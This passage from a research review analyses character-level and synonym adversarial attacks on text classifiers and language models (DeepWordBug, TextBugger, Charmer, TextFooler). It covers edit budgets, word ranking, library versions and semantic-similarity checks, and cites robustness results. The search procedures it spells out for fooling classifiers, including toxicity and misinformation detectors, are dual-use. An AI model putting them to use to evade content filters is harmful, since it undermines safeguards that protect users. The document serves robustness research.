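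In *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026) measured how much a typo disturbs the sequence of tokens. Across five tokenizers, changing one character altered 2.7 to 3.7 tokens on average, while deleting a word altered only 1.0 to 1.7. They then tested nine models that turn sentences into vectors, checking how well the similarity between vectors matched human ratings. The models kept 87–89% of their original score when 10% of the words were deleted, but only 51–63% when 10% of the characters were replaced. This comparison exaggerates the effect of typos, because replacing each letter with a probability of 10% damages about 41% of five-letter words.

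Tao and colleagues' best evidence for the role of tokenization comes from another experiment, in which they gave a character-based model and three subword models the same further training. With 10% of characters replaced, the character-based model kept 70% of its score and the subword models kept 49–55%. When words were missing instead, all four kept 85–90%. Splitting words into subwords therefore seems to explain a good part of the damage from character edits, but not all of it, since the character-based model still lost 30% of its score.

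Tao and colleagues also found that, for the same amount of change in the token sequence, deleting words moved a sentence's vector about three times as far as changing characters did. The fragments of a misspelled word apparently keep some of its meaning.

### Unfamiliar spelling or lost information?

A misspelling might confuse a model because it destroys information, or only because the model has rarely seen that spelling. Sperduti and Moreo's work on scrambled words points mainly to unfamiliarity. They trained small versions of BERT on Wikipedia, one on normal text and one on text with each word's inner letters in alphabetical order, so that "people" became "pelope". After equal training, the normal model averaged 0.712 on a set of language tasks and the scrambled one 0.675. With four times as much training, the scrambled model reached 0.709. The extra training makes this comparison uneven,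 but the order of the inner letters clearly wasn't essential.

Context helps make up for the lost letter order. Sperduti and Moreo hid one word in each of 2.55 million sentences and asked an ordinary BERT to choose between words with the same scrambled form, such as "form" and "from". It chose correctly 96.58% of the time. It did badly on a few pairs with similar uses, and correctly chose "spectre" over "sceptre" in only 39% of cases. But the rest of each sentence was spelt correctly, whereas an attack that misspells many words also damages the context a model needs to recover each one.

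### Random typos in newer models

*TokSuite* isolates the effect of the tokenizer more cleanly than comparisons between existing models. Altıntaş and colleagues trained 14 language models of about a billion parameters each, which differed only in their tokenizers and shared the same architecture, mix of training data and matching starting values. Native speakers altered simple multiple-choice questions in five languages. Typos, scanning errors, spacing mistakes and similar noise lowered accuracy by an average of 15% in English and 21% in the other languages, relative to each model's accuracy on the clean questions.

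The choice of tokenizer mattered, but smaller units didn't guarantee an advantage. The model that processed single bytes lost 14% in English, close to the average. The best result, a loss of 10%, came from TokenMonster, which has a fairly small vocabulary and tends to split a word the same way wherever it appears. The English part of the main test started from only 40 questions, so gaps of a point or two mean little. Altıntaş and colleagues also trained models of three sizes with the same tokenizer and found that size made little difference for most kinds of alteration, with noise as the exception.

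Tao and colleagues report results for text classification, the task DeepWordBug was designed to attack. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 2024 language model, on clean text and then replaced random characters in the test data.

| Characters replaced | News topic (AG's News) | Sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 91% |
| 10% | 76% | 83% |
| 20% | 76% | 71% |
| 30% | 61% | 55% |

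At 20%, about two-thirds of five-letter words contain an error, yet the model sorted news stories as accurately as before. DeepWordBug's ranked edits had cut the 2018 word-based network's accuracy on this dataset by more than half. The tests differ too much to compare exactly, but the newer model clearly tolerates many more errors on this task.

Sentiment classification was more fragile, and at 30% the model did barely better than chance. A news story usually contains many clues to its topic, but the sentiment of a short review may depend on one or two words.

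At the highest noise level, training on noisy text raised accuracy from 55% to 74% on sentiment and from 61% to 66% on news. Tao and colleagues say that this training preserved accuracy on clean text, but accuracy on clean news text fell from 76% to 72%.

The damage also depends on the task. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, tested 18 open models from the Gemma, Qwen and OLMo families in up to 12 languages. Their program, MulTypo, imitates human typing by favouring neighbouring keys and likely slips, and leaves numbers unchanged. With one typo for every ten words, the Qwen models did almost as well as they did without typos on natural language inference, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On school arithmetic problems, the Gemma models' scores fell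 from about 48% to 33% with four typos for every ten words.

Arithmetic problems leave less room for error because misreading one detail can make the answer wrong. But the inference task also makes models look more robust than they are, because it has only three possible answers and guessing scores 33%. One Gemma model scored 56% with few typos and 43% with many, so its lead over guessing fell from 23 points to 10.

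Typos with random letters, like most of DeepWordBug's, can lower a model's accuracy more than realistic ones. With seven typos for every ten words, the same Gemma model solved 38.8% of the arithmetic problems after MulTypo's edits, but only 12.0% after random edits of the same four types. Zhao and colleagues suggest that models handle realistic typos better because their training data contains similar ones. That may be part of the reason, but mistakes from Wikipedia's editing history lowered the score to 16.4%, almost as far as random edits did. Some of those mistakes weren't typos, because they replaced a word with one of a different meaning.

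### Typos aimed at important words

Random typos mostly hit words that have little effect on the prediction, so a model's tolerance of random typos may be weak evidence that it can resist DeepWordBug.

Tsuji and colleagues come closer to testing this. They gave language models dictionary definitions and asked for the word, such as "cygnet" for "a young swan". For each model, they used only definitions that it answered correctly without typos. They used gradients to find the most important tokens in each definition and inserted a random letter or digit into them. One typo lowered accuracy from 100% to 86% for Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, to 93% with 9 billion and to 95% with 27 billion.

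These losses are large for a single typo, though definitions are short, so one word can be a big part of them. The experiment did not include typos in random places for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the damage came from the targeting. The larger models' advantage is also uncertain. Tsuji and colleagues calculated the importance scores with the smallest model in each family, so the typos may have been better aimed at that model than at the larger ones.

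To find the parts of a model that repair typos, the same study switched off the 0.5% of neurons that responded most strongly to misspelt text. In the smallest Gemma model, accuracy on text with typos fell from 86% to 73%, and switching off random neurons had no such effect. But accuracy on clean text fell even further, from 100% to 84%. These neurons evidently do general language processing, so the experiment is weak evidence for a separate typo-repair system.

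A misspelling can also change a model's internal state without making its answer wrong. *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) examines typos in the letters that make up Korean syllables. The typos moved the models' internal states in a characteristic direction, whether or not the answer was right. This direction differed from the one that separated right from wrong answers on questions without typos.

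Running DeepWordBug against a current language model is awkward because the attack requires a probability for each label, and a chatbot normally returns text. *CAMOUFLAGE* (2025), a study of attacks on misinformation detectors, instead trains RoBERTa, a 2019 relative of BERT, to imitate the target and runs DeepWordBug on this imitation. The word ranking then reflects RoBERTa's weaknesses, which the target may not share.

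A language model may also give a label that isn't on the list, such as "happy" when the nearest option is "joy". Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) designed an attack for this situation in *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs*. They train a substitute model on groups of similar answers, use it to find the most vulnerable words, and send only the finished text to the target. They report success rates of over 40% against several language models, including some GPT models. So choosing words by importance can still work against newer models, even without their scores. It is less clear how much ranking adds to the effect of misspellings, since none of these recent typo studies compares ranked and random misspellings on the same model.

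## Edit distance and how much of the text gets changed

The only limit on how far DeepWordBug can alter a text is a maximum edit distance, which Gao and colleagues set at 30 in their main tests. Whether 30 is a large change depends on what edit distance counts and how long the texts are.

### How edit distance works

Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*, define edit distance, the smallest number of single-character edits between two strings, with a rule that compares the strings from left to right:

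- If one string is empty, the distance is the length of the other.
- If both strings start with the same character, remove it from both. The distance stays the same.
- If they start with different characters, the distance is 1 plus the smallest of three distances: the one left after removing the first character from both strings (a substitution), from the original only (a deletion) or from the altered string only (an insertion).

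The edit distance between "heart" and "herat" is 2. Both start with "he", which leaves "art" and "rat". These start with different letters, so one edit is needed, and it leaves one of three pairs: "rt" and "at", "rt" and "rat", or "art" and "at". Each pair is one edit apart, so the total is 1 + 1 = 2. Swapping two different neighbouring letters always counts as 2 edits, although a typist would call it one mistake. DeepWordBug's edit limit works the same way, counting a swap as 2 and any other edit as 1.

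Edit distance doesn't measure changes in meaning. Changing "not" to "now" is one edit, and it turns "I would not go back" into "I would now go back", which reverses the review. Changing "favorite" to "favorlte" is also one edit, but the meaning stays clear. Gao and colleagues accepted that a limit on edit distance can't guarantee a coherent sentence, but defended the limit by citing research on how well people read text with a small number of typos. That defence holds only if the number of typos is small relative to the length of the text, and a raw count doesn't account for length.

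One remedy is to divide by length. Lewoniewski, Stolarski and colleagues (2024), in *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024*, describe a contest in attacking misinformation detectors that used this score:

character score = 1 − (edit distance ÷ length of the longer text)

A score of 1 means that nothing has changed. A 40-word news item has roughly 240 characters, counting spaces, so 30 edits give it a score of 1 − 30/240 = 0.875. That is close to 1, but 30 of the 40 words may contain an error, because one wrong letter is enough to misspell a word. The share of words changed is therefore a better guide to how the text looks.

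The character score is also a poor guide to whether an attack preserves meaning. Lewoniewski and colleagues tested BERT-Attack, which replaces whole words with substitutes proposed by BERT, on five kinds of text and three classifiers. Its average character scores all fell between 0.89 and 0.99, while its average meaning scores, which came from a separate language model, ranged from 0.43 to 0.73. Against one classifier, fact-checking texts and Twitter threads had almost the same character scores (0.95 and 0.96), but the fact-checking texts scored 0.72 for meaning and the threads only 0.45. The contest multiplied the two scores, so an attack couldn't win with a low edit distance alone.

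### A budget of 30 as a share of the text

DeepWordBug edits each word once, in ranked order, so 30 one-letter edits change 30 different words. The table compares this number with the length of the texts in the 2018 tests.

| Dataset | Mean length in words | Share changed at the mean | Median length in words | Share changed at the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG's News | 40.6 | 74% | 40 | 75% |
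| DBPedia (encyclopedia entries) | 54.5 | 55% | 56 | 54% |
| Amazon reviews | about 83 | 36% | about 75 | 40% |
| Yahoo! questions | 85.2 | 35% | 57 | 53% |
| Yelp reviews | about 130 | 23% | about 100 | 30% |
| Enron emails | 190 | 16% | 150 | 20% |

The median often describes a typical text's length better than the mean, because a few very long texts pull up the mean. Half of the Yahoo! texts have 57 words or fewer, so the attack can misspell more than half of the words in each. If a text is shorter than the budget, the attack misspells every word, according to the code page Gao and colleagues published as QData.

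Gao and colleagues argued that they changed far fewer words than their texts contained. Their example was the Enron emails, the longest texts in the eight datasets, with 30 words changed out of 190. On AG's News, which they used for several other experiments, the attack could change three words out of four.

The attack heavily edited one of the Enron emails, a message about the east Texas gas system, which now begins "sujbect woulg yuo hvae an". In the passage printed in the paper, 14 of the 23 words are misspelt, with a total edit distance of 21. In the printed part of the refinancing email, the attack changed only two words, with a total edit distance of 4. Both emails fooled the filter, but only the second could pass for careless typing.

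There is some evidence that many of the 30 edits did not help the attack. Swapping two letters counts as two edits, so a limit of 30 allows swaps in only 15 words, or about 37% of an average news item. Swaps still lowered accuracy on AG's News almost as much as one-letter substitutions, which could change twice as many words. Substituting two letters per word also limits the attack to 15 words, and it lowered accuracy slightly more. Misspelling another 15 words therefore apparently did little to lower accuracy further. However, QData's page gives the limit as a number of words, not letters. If the experiment did the same, all three attacks changed 30 words, and comparing them doesn't show whether the extra edits helped.

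### Why DeepWordBug edits too much

The published algorithm never checks the prediction between edits, so a text whose label would change after two edits still gets all 30. Gao and colleagues report that a budget of 5 edits was enough to fool the classifier on many texts, which means at least 25 of the 30 edits to those texts were unnecessary.

The algorithm also picks letters at random. This matters little against a word-based classifier, because almost any misspelling turns the word into the unknown token. Against a subword model, different misspellings of the same word produce different fragments, and some change the prediction much more than others. An attacker who doesn't compare them will often choose a weak one and then have to misspell more words.

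An attack can misspell important words while checking the label as it goes and comparing several misspellings of each word, as one later version of DeepWordBug does.

### Three attacks called DeepWordBug

Researchers who compare a new attack with DeepWordBug usually run DeepWordBug from a software library instead of using the 2018 code. QData's own page now directs users to one such library, TextAttack. TextAttack's version differs from the original, and the version in another library, OpenAttack, differs from both.

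| | 2018 paper | TextAttack | OpenAttack, default settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | Edit distance of 30 | Edit distance of 30 | 5 words |
| Edit to each word | Random | Best of four candidates | One random letter replaced by a look-alike |
| Common words such as "the" | Can change | Stay the same | Can change |
| Word ranking | Any of four scores | Replace-1 | Replace-1 |
| Checks whether the label has changed | Never | After each word | Once, at the end |

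TextAttack generates a swap, a substitution, a deletion and an insertion for each word and keeps whichever works best. The search continues until it reaches its goal or has nothing left to try (TextAttack documentation, *search methods*). According to notes in the code, this search comes from TextFooler, so the library's version of DeepWordBug combines DeepWordBug's edits with TextFooler's search.

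Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *TextAttack*, report that their modified version of the 2018 algorithm succeeded on 83.4% of AG's News items against a word-based LSTM. It changed 19.4% of the words, or about 8 in an average item, whereas the original could change 74%. Most of this reduction must come from stopping as soon as the label changes. Choosing the best of four misspellings can't explain much of it, since a word-based model treats nearly all misspellings alike.

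Stopping early helped less against BERT. On AG's News, the same version succeeded on 60.7% of items and changed 25.1% of the words. It did better on SST-2, a set of short film reviews, where it succeeded on 81.3% of items and changed 18.9% of the words. On the much longer IMDB reviews, it succeeded on 80.9% and changed only 5.3% of the words.

The OpenAttack version has the opposite problem, because it changes at most five words however long the text is. In each word, it replaces one letter with a character that looks the same, such as a Cyrillic "е" for a Latin "e". QData calls this kind of edit the best performing on its page, but the 2018 paper didn't include it. The program makes all five changes before it checks the label, so it can make more edits than necessary on an easy text and too few on a hard one.

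The code also has two bugs, which the default settings avoid. If a user asks for swaps instead of look-alikes, the program calls a scoring function by mistake and can't run. If a user chooses the Head, Tail or Combined score, the program sorts the words in the wrong direction and attacks the least important ones first.

*OpenAttack* (Zeng, Qi and colleagues, 2020) reports that this version of DeepWordBug needed only 22 queries per text but succeeded on 46% of SST-2 reviews against BERT, compared with 81.3% for the other library's version on the same task. The paper gives its average edit distance as 7.9, which is odd, because replacing one letter in each of five words can't add up to more than 5. The tests may have used other settings, or the program may have changed the spacing when it put the text back together.

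A result for "DeepWordBug" in a later paper therefore means little unless the reader knows which version produced it. Lewoniewski and colleagues, for example, took their baseline attacks from OpenAttack. A version that stops after five words is easier for a new attack to beat.

### TextBugger: choosing the most damaging edit

In *TEXTBUGGER*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2018) tried to make misspelling attacks more efficient. Their attack first runs the classifier on each sentence separately and discards sentences whose label differs from that of the whole text. It starts with the remaining sentence that the classifier labels with the most confidence and ranks the words in that sentence by deletion score.

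It then creates up to five altered versions of the top-ranked word. The table shows how each type of edit changes "foolish" and the resulting edit distance.

| Type of edit | Rule | Result | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert | Put a space inside a word of fewer than six letters | f oolish | 1 |
| Delete | Remove any letter except the first or last | folish | 1 |
| Swap | Swap two inner letters in a word of more than four letters | fooilsh | 2 |
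| Substitute a character | Use a look-alike or a neighbouring key | fo0lish | 1 |
| Substitute a word | Use one of the five nearest words in a set of word vectors | silly | 6 |

Replacing "foolish" with "silly" is by far the biggest of the five changes by edit distance, but it is the only one that leaves the text correctly spelt. The example of an inserted space breaks the attack's own rule, because "foolish" has seven letters.

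TextBugger submits each version to the classifier and keeps the one that lowers the probability of the original label most. It then measures the sentence-encoder similarity between the whole altered text and the original. If the similarity is 0.8 or below, the attack fails and stops. If the label has changed, it stops and returns the altered text. Otherwise it moves on to the next word.

Li and colleagues tested TextBugger and DeepWordBug on commercial sentiment services of the time. They set DeepWordBug to change a fixed 10% of the words, which is about 22 words in an average IMDB review. The table gives some of their results on the IMDB reviews.

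| Service | DeepWordBug's success rate | TextBugger's success rate | Words changed by TextBugger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon AWS | 68.1% | 100% | 1.2% |
| Microsoft Azure | 56.3% | 100% | 5.7% |
| IBM Watson | 34.5% | 97.1% | 8.6% |
| Google Cloud | 43.6% | 70.1% | 1.9% |
| TheySay | 9.5% | 94.3% | 4.1% |

Against Amazon's service, TextBugger needed to change only two or three words per review. In a separate test on toxic comments, it changed more words than DeepWordBug against one service, Aylien's offensive-language detector. TextBugger altered 32% of the words there and succeeded 68.4% of the time, while DeepWordBug altered its usual 10% and succeeded 53.1% of the time.

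Li and colleagues attribute the difference to DeepWordBug's random choice of edits. Their data support this, because the most common successful edit was inserting a space against Amazon and Microsoft but substituting characters against IBM. An attack that picks edits at random can't exploit the weakness of a particular service. But the test doesn't show how many words DeepWordBug needed to change, since the researchers fixed its share of changed words at 10%, while TextBugger could stop when it succeeded.

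A user study included 500 original texts and 500 altered ones that had all fooled a classifier. The 297 participants judged whether reviews were positive or negative and whether comments were toxic, and marked any words that looked suspicious. Participants gave the original label to 94.9% of the altered texts and the correct label to 95.5% of the unaltered ones. They found only 30.1% of the attack's edits, compared with 38.0% of the existing errors in the texts.

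This is good evidence that TextBugger's edits rarely hide whether a review is favourable. It is weaker evidence that people could read the altered words, since someone can judge a 200-word review correctly while skipping ten misspelt words. It also provides no evidence about DeepWordBug at its full budget, because no participant saw a text with errors in three-quarters of its words.

### Charmer: how few edits are enough?

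TextBugger chooses a word first and then decides how to edit it. Charmer, an attack by Abad Rocamora and colleagues, instead searches the whole text for the most damaging single-character edit, so it is a good test of whether misspelling attacks need to change as much of the text as they do.

Charmer measures damage by a margin:

margin = highest score of any other label − score of the original label

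The margin starts below zero, and the label changes when it rises above zero. The attack works in rounds:

1. List every place where an edit could go. A text of L characters has 2L + 1 such places: the L characters themselves, the gaps between them and the two ends.
2. Put a space in each place in turn, or delete the character if it is already a space, and record the margin. Keep the 20 places where the margin rises most.
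3. At each of these 20 places, try every character in the alphabet as well as deletion. Keep the one altered text with the highest margin.
4. Stop if the label has changed. Otherwise start again from the altered text, up to a limit of 10 edits, or 20 for AG's News.

An average SST-2 review has about 214 places for an edit. With an alphabet of 60 characters, that allows about 13,000 versions with one edit and up to 170 million with two. The shortlist of 20 reduces each round to about 1,400 queries. Abad Rocamora and colleagues found that a longer list raised the success rate only slightly.

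They compared Charmer with other attacks on BERT and on Llama 2-Chat 7B, a language model from 2023. The table includes a 2019 attack by Danish Pruthi and colleagues, which also looks for the best typo at every step but allows only ordinary typing errors. Charmer-Fast is a quicker version that keeps one place in each round instead of 20. "Similarity" is sentence-encoder similarity.

| Model and dataset | Attack | Success rate | Mean edit distance | Similarity |
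|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, AG's News | DeepWordBug | 60.51% | 11.75 | 0.78 |
| | TextBugger | 50.85% | 19.79 | 0.90 |
| | Pruthi's attack | 90.02% | 6.25 | 0.86 |
| | Charmer | 98.51% | 3.68 | 0.95 |
| BERT, SST-2 | DeepWordBug | 81.39% | 3.74 | 0.80 |
| | TextBugger | 68.49% | 5.97 | 0.91 |
| | Pruthi's attack | 90.94% | 2.22 | 0.85 |
| | Charmer | 100% | 1.47 | 0.90 |
| Llama 2, SST-2 | DeepWordBug | 50.82% | 5.24 | 0.73 |
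| | TextBugger | 41.89% | 8.99 | 0.89 |
| | Charmer-Fast | 95.47% | 2.55 | 0.83 |

DeepWordBug's success rates against BERT are almost identical to those Morris and colleagues reported, so the version tested was evidently the library one that stops when the label changes. Even so, it used about three times as many edits as Charmer on AG's News and failed on many more texts. The real gap is probably wider, because the average distances seem to cover only successful attacks, and DeepWordBug's average therefore leaves out the difficult texts that only Charmer attacked successfully. Charmer also had a smaller budget, 20 edits instead of 30.

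Most of DeepWordBug's edits were therefore unnecessary, even after the library fixed its stopping rule. On SST-2, one well-chosen character edit was enough to change BERT's prediction for 64% of the reviews it had classified correctly.

Charmer can make edits that a typist wouldn't, such as inserting punctuation, changing the first letter of a word and editing the same word repeatedly. This freedom also matters for its tests against spelling correction, but it explains little of Charmer's advantage on SST-2, which comes mostly from its careful search. When Abad Rocamora and colleagues restricted it to one lower-case letter per word, never the first or last and never in a word of fewer than four letters, it still succeeded on 96.65% of reviews with 1.86 edits on average. DeepWordBug made twice as many edits under looser rules.

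TextBugger also has a lower success rate and a higher edit distance than DeepWordBug in this comparison, which reverses the earlier result. The models are different, but the change fits the view that TextBugger's lead in 2018 came largely from stopping early and choosing its edits, which the library's version of DeepWordBug also does. TextBugger still has its similarity threshold, which rules out some successful attacks but gives it the better similarity score.

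Edit distance and similarity conflict even more sharply for TextFooler, which replaces whole words. On AG's News, its average edit distance was 53, more than four times DeepWordBug's, but its similarity was also higher, at 0.84.

How many unnecessary edits DeepWordBug makes depends on the length of the text. In RTE, the model has to decide whether a short sentence follows from a passage, and the attack may alter only the short sentence. DeepWordBug averaged 1.64 edits on this task and Charmer 1.55, since there were so few words to change. But DeepWordBug succeeded on only 65.67% of the texts, compared with 97.01% for Charmer.

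To attack Llama 2, the researchers placed instructions before and after each review and measured the probability that the model would give each label as its next word. Queries to such a large model take a lot of computation, so they added a step similar to DeepWordBug's, hiding each token in turn to find the important ones and searching for edits only there. Ranking before editing evidently works well if the attacker chooses the edit carefully.

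DeepWordBug's remaining advantage is speed. Against BERT on AG's News, it took 0.81 seconds per text, compared with 8.74 for Charmer and 3.12 for Charmer-Fast. An attacker who pays for each query, or who fears that thousands of queries will attract attention, may prefer a clumsier text that takes fewer queries to produce.

Making fewer edits doesn't make an attack more likely to preserve meaning, either. Abad Rocamora and colleagues say that character-level attacks easily preserve meaning, and a similarity of 0.95 on AG's News seems to support this. But Charmer selects the character edit that changes the prediction most, and in a sentiment task that may be the one that turns "not" into "now". The new prediction would then be correct, but the attack would still count as a success with only one edit.

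## Meaning preservation and semantic checks

Many attacks published since DeepWordBug include an automatic check that the altered text still means the same as the original. The check is meant to rule out edits that reverse the meaning, such as changing "not" to "now". It usually compares vectors representing the two texts, and readers often disagree with the result.

### Meaning, label and original words

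Papers on text attacks tend to treat three requirements as one: the altered text should mean the same as the original, its correct label should stay the same, and readers should be able to work out the original words. An edit can meet one and fail another.

| Change | Task | Same meaning? | Same correct label? | Can readers recover the original? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "heart" to "herat" | Sentiment of a film review | Yes | Yes | Yes |
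| "totally estranged" to "fully estranged" | Sentiment of a film review | Yes | Yes | No |
| "why" to "wherefore" | Modern or Early Modern English | Yes | No | No |
| "patients in Singapore" to "patients in Malaysia" | Topic of a news story | No | Yes | No |
| "a summer's day" to "a winter's day" | Poem or news story | No | Yes | Yes, if they know the line |

The swaps to "fully" and "Malaysia" are actual outputs of TextFooler, the synonym attack. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang and Lee, 2022) reprints the "Malaysia" example, in which the attack also changed "arthritis" to "bursitis".

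The task determines how much a change in meaning matters. Jin and colleagues give the example of a model that has to decide whether "a kid is running" follows from "a kid with red hat is running". It does, but if an attack changes "a kid is running" to "a girl is running", the conclusion no longer follows, since the kid might be a boy. The same swap in a film review would not change the sentiment.

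Numbers are especially hard to recover. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that a spelling corrector can use only what the altered text still contains, and an altered number is still a valid number with no similarly spelled dictionary word. If a typo turns "20 minutes" into "50 minutes" in a complaint about slow service, the review is still negative, but readers can't tell that the original wait was 20 minutes.

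DeepWordBug relies on readers being able to correct its misspellings, which restores the original meaning and label. Synonym attacks can't rely on this, because a reader who sees "fully" has no reason to think it replaced "totally". They need some other assurance that the meaning is the same.

### Similarity as an angle

Training teaches a sentence encoder to give similar vectors to texts of similar meaning. The cosine of the angle between two vectors u and v is

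cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Here u · v is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖u‖ is the length of u. The cosine is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For the two-entry vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), the cosine is 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96. Real encoders produce vectors with hundreds of entries.

Many attacks use Google's Universal Sentence Encoder to check that meaning is preserved. Morris and colleagues report that its similarity scores have a correlation of 0.78 with human ratings on a standard set of sentence pairs, compared with 0.87 for a version of BERT trained to score similarity.

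Some papers report angular similarity, which is 1 minus the angle divided by π, instead of cosine similarity. This makes thresholds look stricter or looser than they are. *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Hauser, Meng and colleagues, 2021) points out that TextFooler's angular threshold of 0.841 equals a cosine of 0.878. An angular threshold of 0.9 equals a cosine of about 0.95.

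The same formula works for single words. Many attacks use counter-fitted word vectors so that opposites such as "east" and "west" don't count as similar. Counter-fitting adjusts ordinary vectors after training, pulling synonyms together and pushing antonyms apart.

If every word vector has length 1, a minimum cosine is the same thing as a maximum distance, because

‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2 cos(u, v)

This helps in comparing attacks that use different measures. A 2018 attack by Moustafa Alzantot and colleagues, usually called the genetic attack, allows a squared distance of up to 0.5, which equals a cosine of at least 0.75. Most later papers give TextFooler's minimum cosine as 0.5, which allows a squared distance of up to 1. (Jin and colleagues' own paper gives 0.7.)

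### What the scores miss

A misspelt text can get a low similarity score because its meaning has changed or because the encoder represents the misspellings poorly. Sentence encoders, like subword classifiers, mostly split misspelt words into fragments, so the text's vector can end up far from the original's even when a reader understands the text perfectly.

How much typos lower a similarity score depends heavily on the encoder. Tao and colleagues tested nine encoders. When 10% of characters were wrong, the best and worst encoders differed by 12 percentage points in the share of their score that they kept, but they differed by only 2 points when 10% of words were missing. The choice of encoder accounted for 60% of the variation in how similarity responded to wrong characters, and 14% for missing words. A typo affects a reader the same way whichever encoder a researcher picks, so much of the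 score must reflect the encoder. A threshold chosen for one encoder may also be far too strict or too loose for another.

Encoders with the same tokenizer reacted more alike, which suggests a further problem for an attacker who uses an encoder to check misspellings. If the encoder and the victim classifier split words in the same way, the misspellings that most confuse the classifier may also get the lowest similarity scores, and the check will reject them even if readers understand them easily. Training on misspelt text reduces the problem only slightly. After Tao and colleagues trained an encoder partly on pairs of clean and misspelt sentences, it kept 59% of its score, up from 52%.

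Word vectors are no help here, because most misspellings don't have one.

Encoders can also make the opposite mistake and give a high score to a text whose meaning has changed. Chiang and Lee took news items that TextFooler had attacked and replaced up to ten of the attacked words in each with words of one kind, such as synonyms or antonyms. They measured similarity with the Universal Sentence Encoder, using only the words around each change, as TextFooler does. Antonyms lowered the score about as much as synonyms did. Even random common words usually left it above about 0.80, although ten words are a quarter of an average news item. Attacks often set their thresholds at around 0.85 or lower. Chiang and Lee say this is to be expected because most encoders aren't trained to distinguish sentences that share most of their words.

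In Jin and colleagues' classification tests, the share of changed words explained 94% of the variation in sentence-encoder similarity. They took this as a sign that both numbers are useful measures of how much a text has changed. But if the two are so closely correlated, the encoder adds little to a count of the changed words, and that count doesn't measure how good the substitutes are.

In tests by Abad Rocamora and colleagues on AG's News, DeepWordBug had a lower similarity score than TextFooler, but this is poor evidence that its misspellings lost more meaning. In one story from the same dataset, about a contest for private spaceflight, TextFooler changed the "$10 million" prize to "10 billion" and the "manned rocket" to a "desolate bomb".

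### How TextFooler turns a check into a constraint

A similarity score can serve as a measure of finished texts or as a constraint that rejects candidates during the search. TextFooler uses it as a constraint. After ranking the words, the attack works down the list:

1. Find up to 50 words whose counter-fitted vectors are closest to that of the target word and above the minimum cosine.
2. Keep those with the same part of speech.
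3. Put each remaining candidate into the text and compare the sentence-encoder vectors before and after. Discard the candidate if the similarity is below the threshold.
4. If any remaining candidate changes the label, choose the one with the highest similarity and stop.
5. Otherwise, choose the candidate that lowers the probability of the original label most, and go on to the next word.

The attack replaces each word with the most damaging candidate that the thresholds allow, and prefers the most similar candidate only for the last replacement. The thresholds therefore largely determine how good the text will be. Hauser and colleagues found that TextFooler and three similar attacks all tended to pick words with low similarity to the original.

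The result of a semantic check also depends on which text each candidate is compared with. Jin and colleagues describe step 3 as a comparison with the original, but their pseudocode compares each candidate with the text as altered so far. BAE, a 2020 attack that takes its substitutes from a language model, also compares each version with the one before. Every change can then pass the check even as the text's meaning moves further from the original.

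To test the sentence-encoder constraint, Jin and colleagues removed it and attacked BERT again. On MR, a set of short film reviews, after-attack accuracy fell from 11.5% to 6.2%, and average similarity fell from 0.65 to 0.58. The attack changed "melrose place" to "melrose mise" without the constraint and to "melrose spot" with it. In another review, it changed "very expressive" to "very diction" without the constraint and to "very affective" with it. The constraint clearly removes some nonsense, but it still allowed "affective", which doesn't mean "expressive".

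Jin and colleagues also asked people to judge the output. On MR, the judges gave altered texts the same label as the originals 92% of the time. They rated the grammar of the altered texts 4.01 out of 5, compared with 4.22 for the originals. They also judged whether each altered text was similar to the original (scored as 1), ambiguous (0.5) or dissimilar (0), and the average score was 0.91.

### Asking readers about meaning

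Morris and colleagues thought the question about similarity was too easy. Two texts that share nearly all their words look similar even if one changed word reverses the meaning. They instead asked raters how strongly they agreed that "the changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning", on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The raters saw the two versions side by side with the differences highlighted. For each attack and dataset, the researchers picked 100 successful attacks at random and collected ten ratings of each.

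TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack's 2.70. A score of 3 means "not sure", and Morris and colleagues proposed 4 ("agree") as the minimum for a valid attack. The two averages aren't strictly comparable, because TextFooler attacked BERT on three datasets, while the genetic attack targeted an LSTM on IMDB reviews. Readers also disagreed with each other, and on average only about five of the ten chose the most common answer.

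The examples help explain the low scores. In one review, TextFooler changed "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The classifier's prediction switched from positive to negative, and a person might well read the new version as negative too. In other reviews, "hardly memorable" became "just memorable" and a "powerful" story became a "pompous" one.

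According to LanguageTool, an automatic grammar checker, 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of the genetic attack's contained more errors than the originals. Many were errors that people seldom make. Across 3,115 texts, cases of "a" or "an" before a plural rose from 20 to 294, as in "a grates, lanky flick". Wrong verb forms after words like "can't" rose from 25 to 328.

In a separate test, people saw a mixture of original MR reviews and TextFooler's versions and guessed which ones a computer had altered. They were right 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. They recognised 57% of the altered texts and wrongly suspected 19% of the originals. Readers who had no original for comparison therefore often missed TextFooler's changes, even though readers who saw both versions doubted that the meaning was the same.

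### Stricter thresholds

Morris and colleagues then built TFAdjusted, a stricter version of TextFooler with thresholds based on human judgement. They showed people pairs of words and asked whether replacing one with the other would generally preserve a sentence's meaning. Based on the answers, they set the minimum cosine similarity between word vectors at 0.9. Keeping that threshold fixed, they generated texts at sentence-encoder thresholds from 0.95 to 0.99, and chose 0.98 because readers agreed on average that those texts kept their meaning. They also used LanguageTool to reject any change that introduced an error. TFAdjusted uses the BERT-based encoder instead of Google's, so its 0.98 isn't directly comparable to TextFooler's 0.878.

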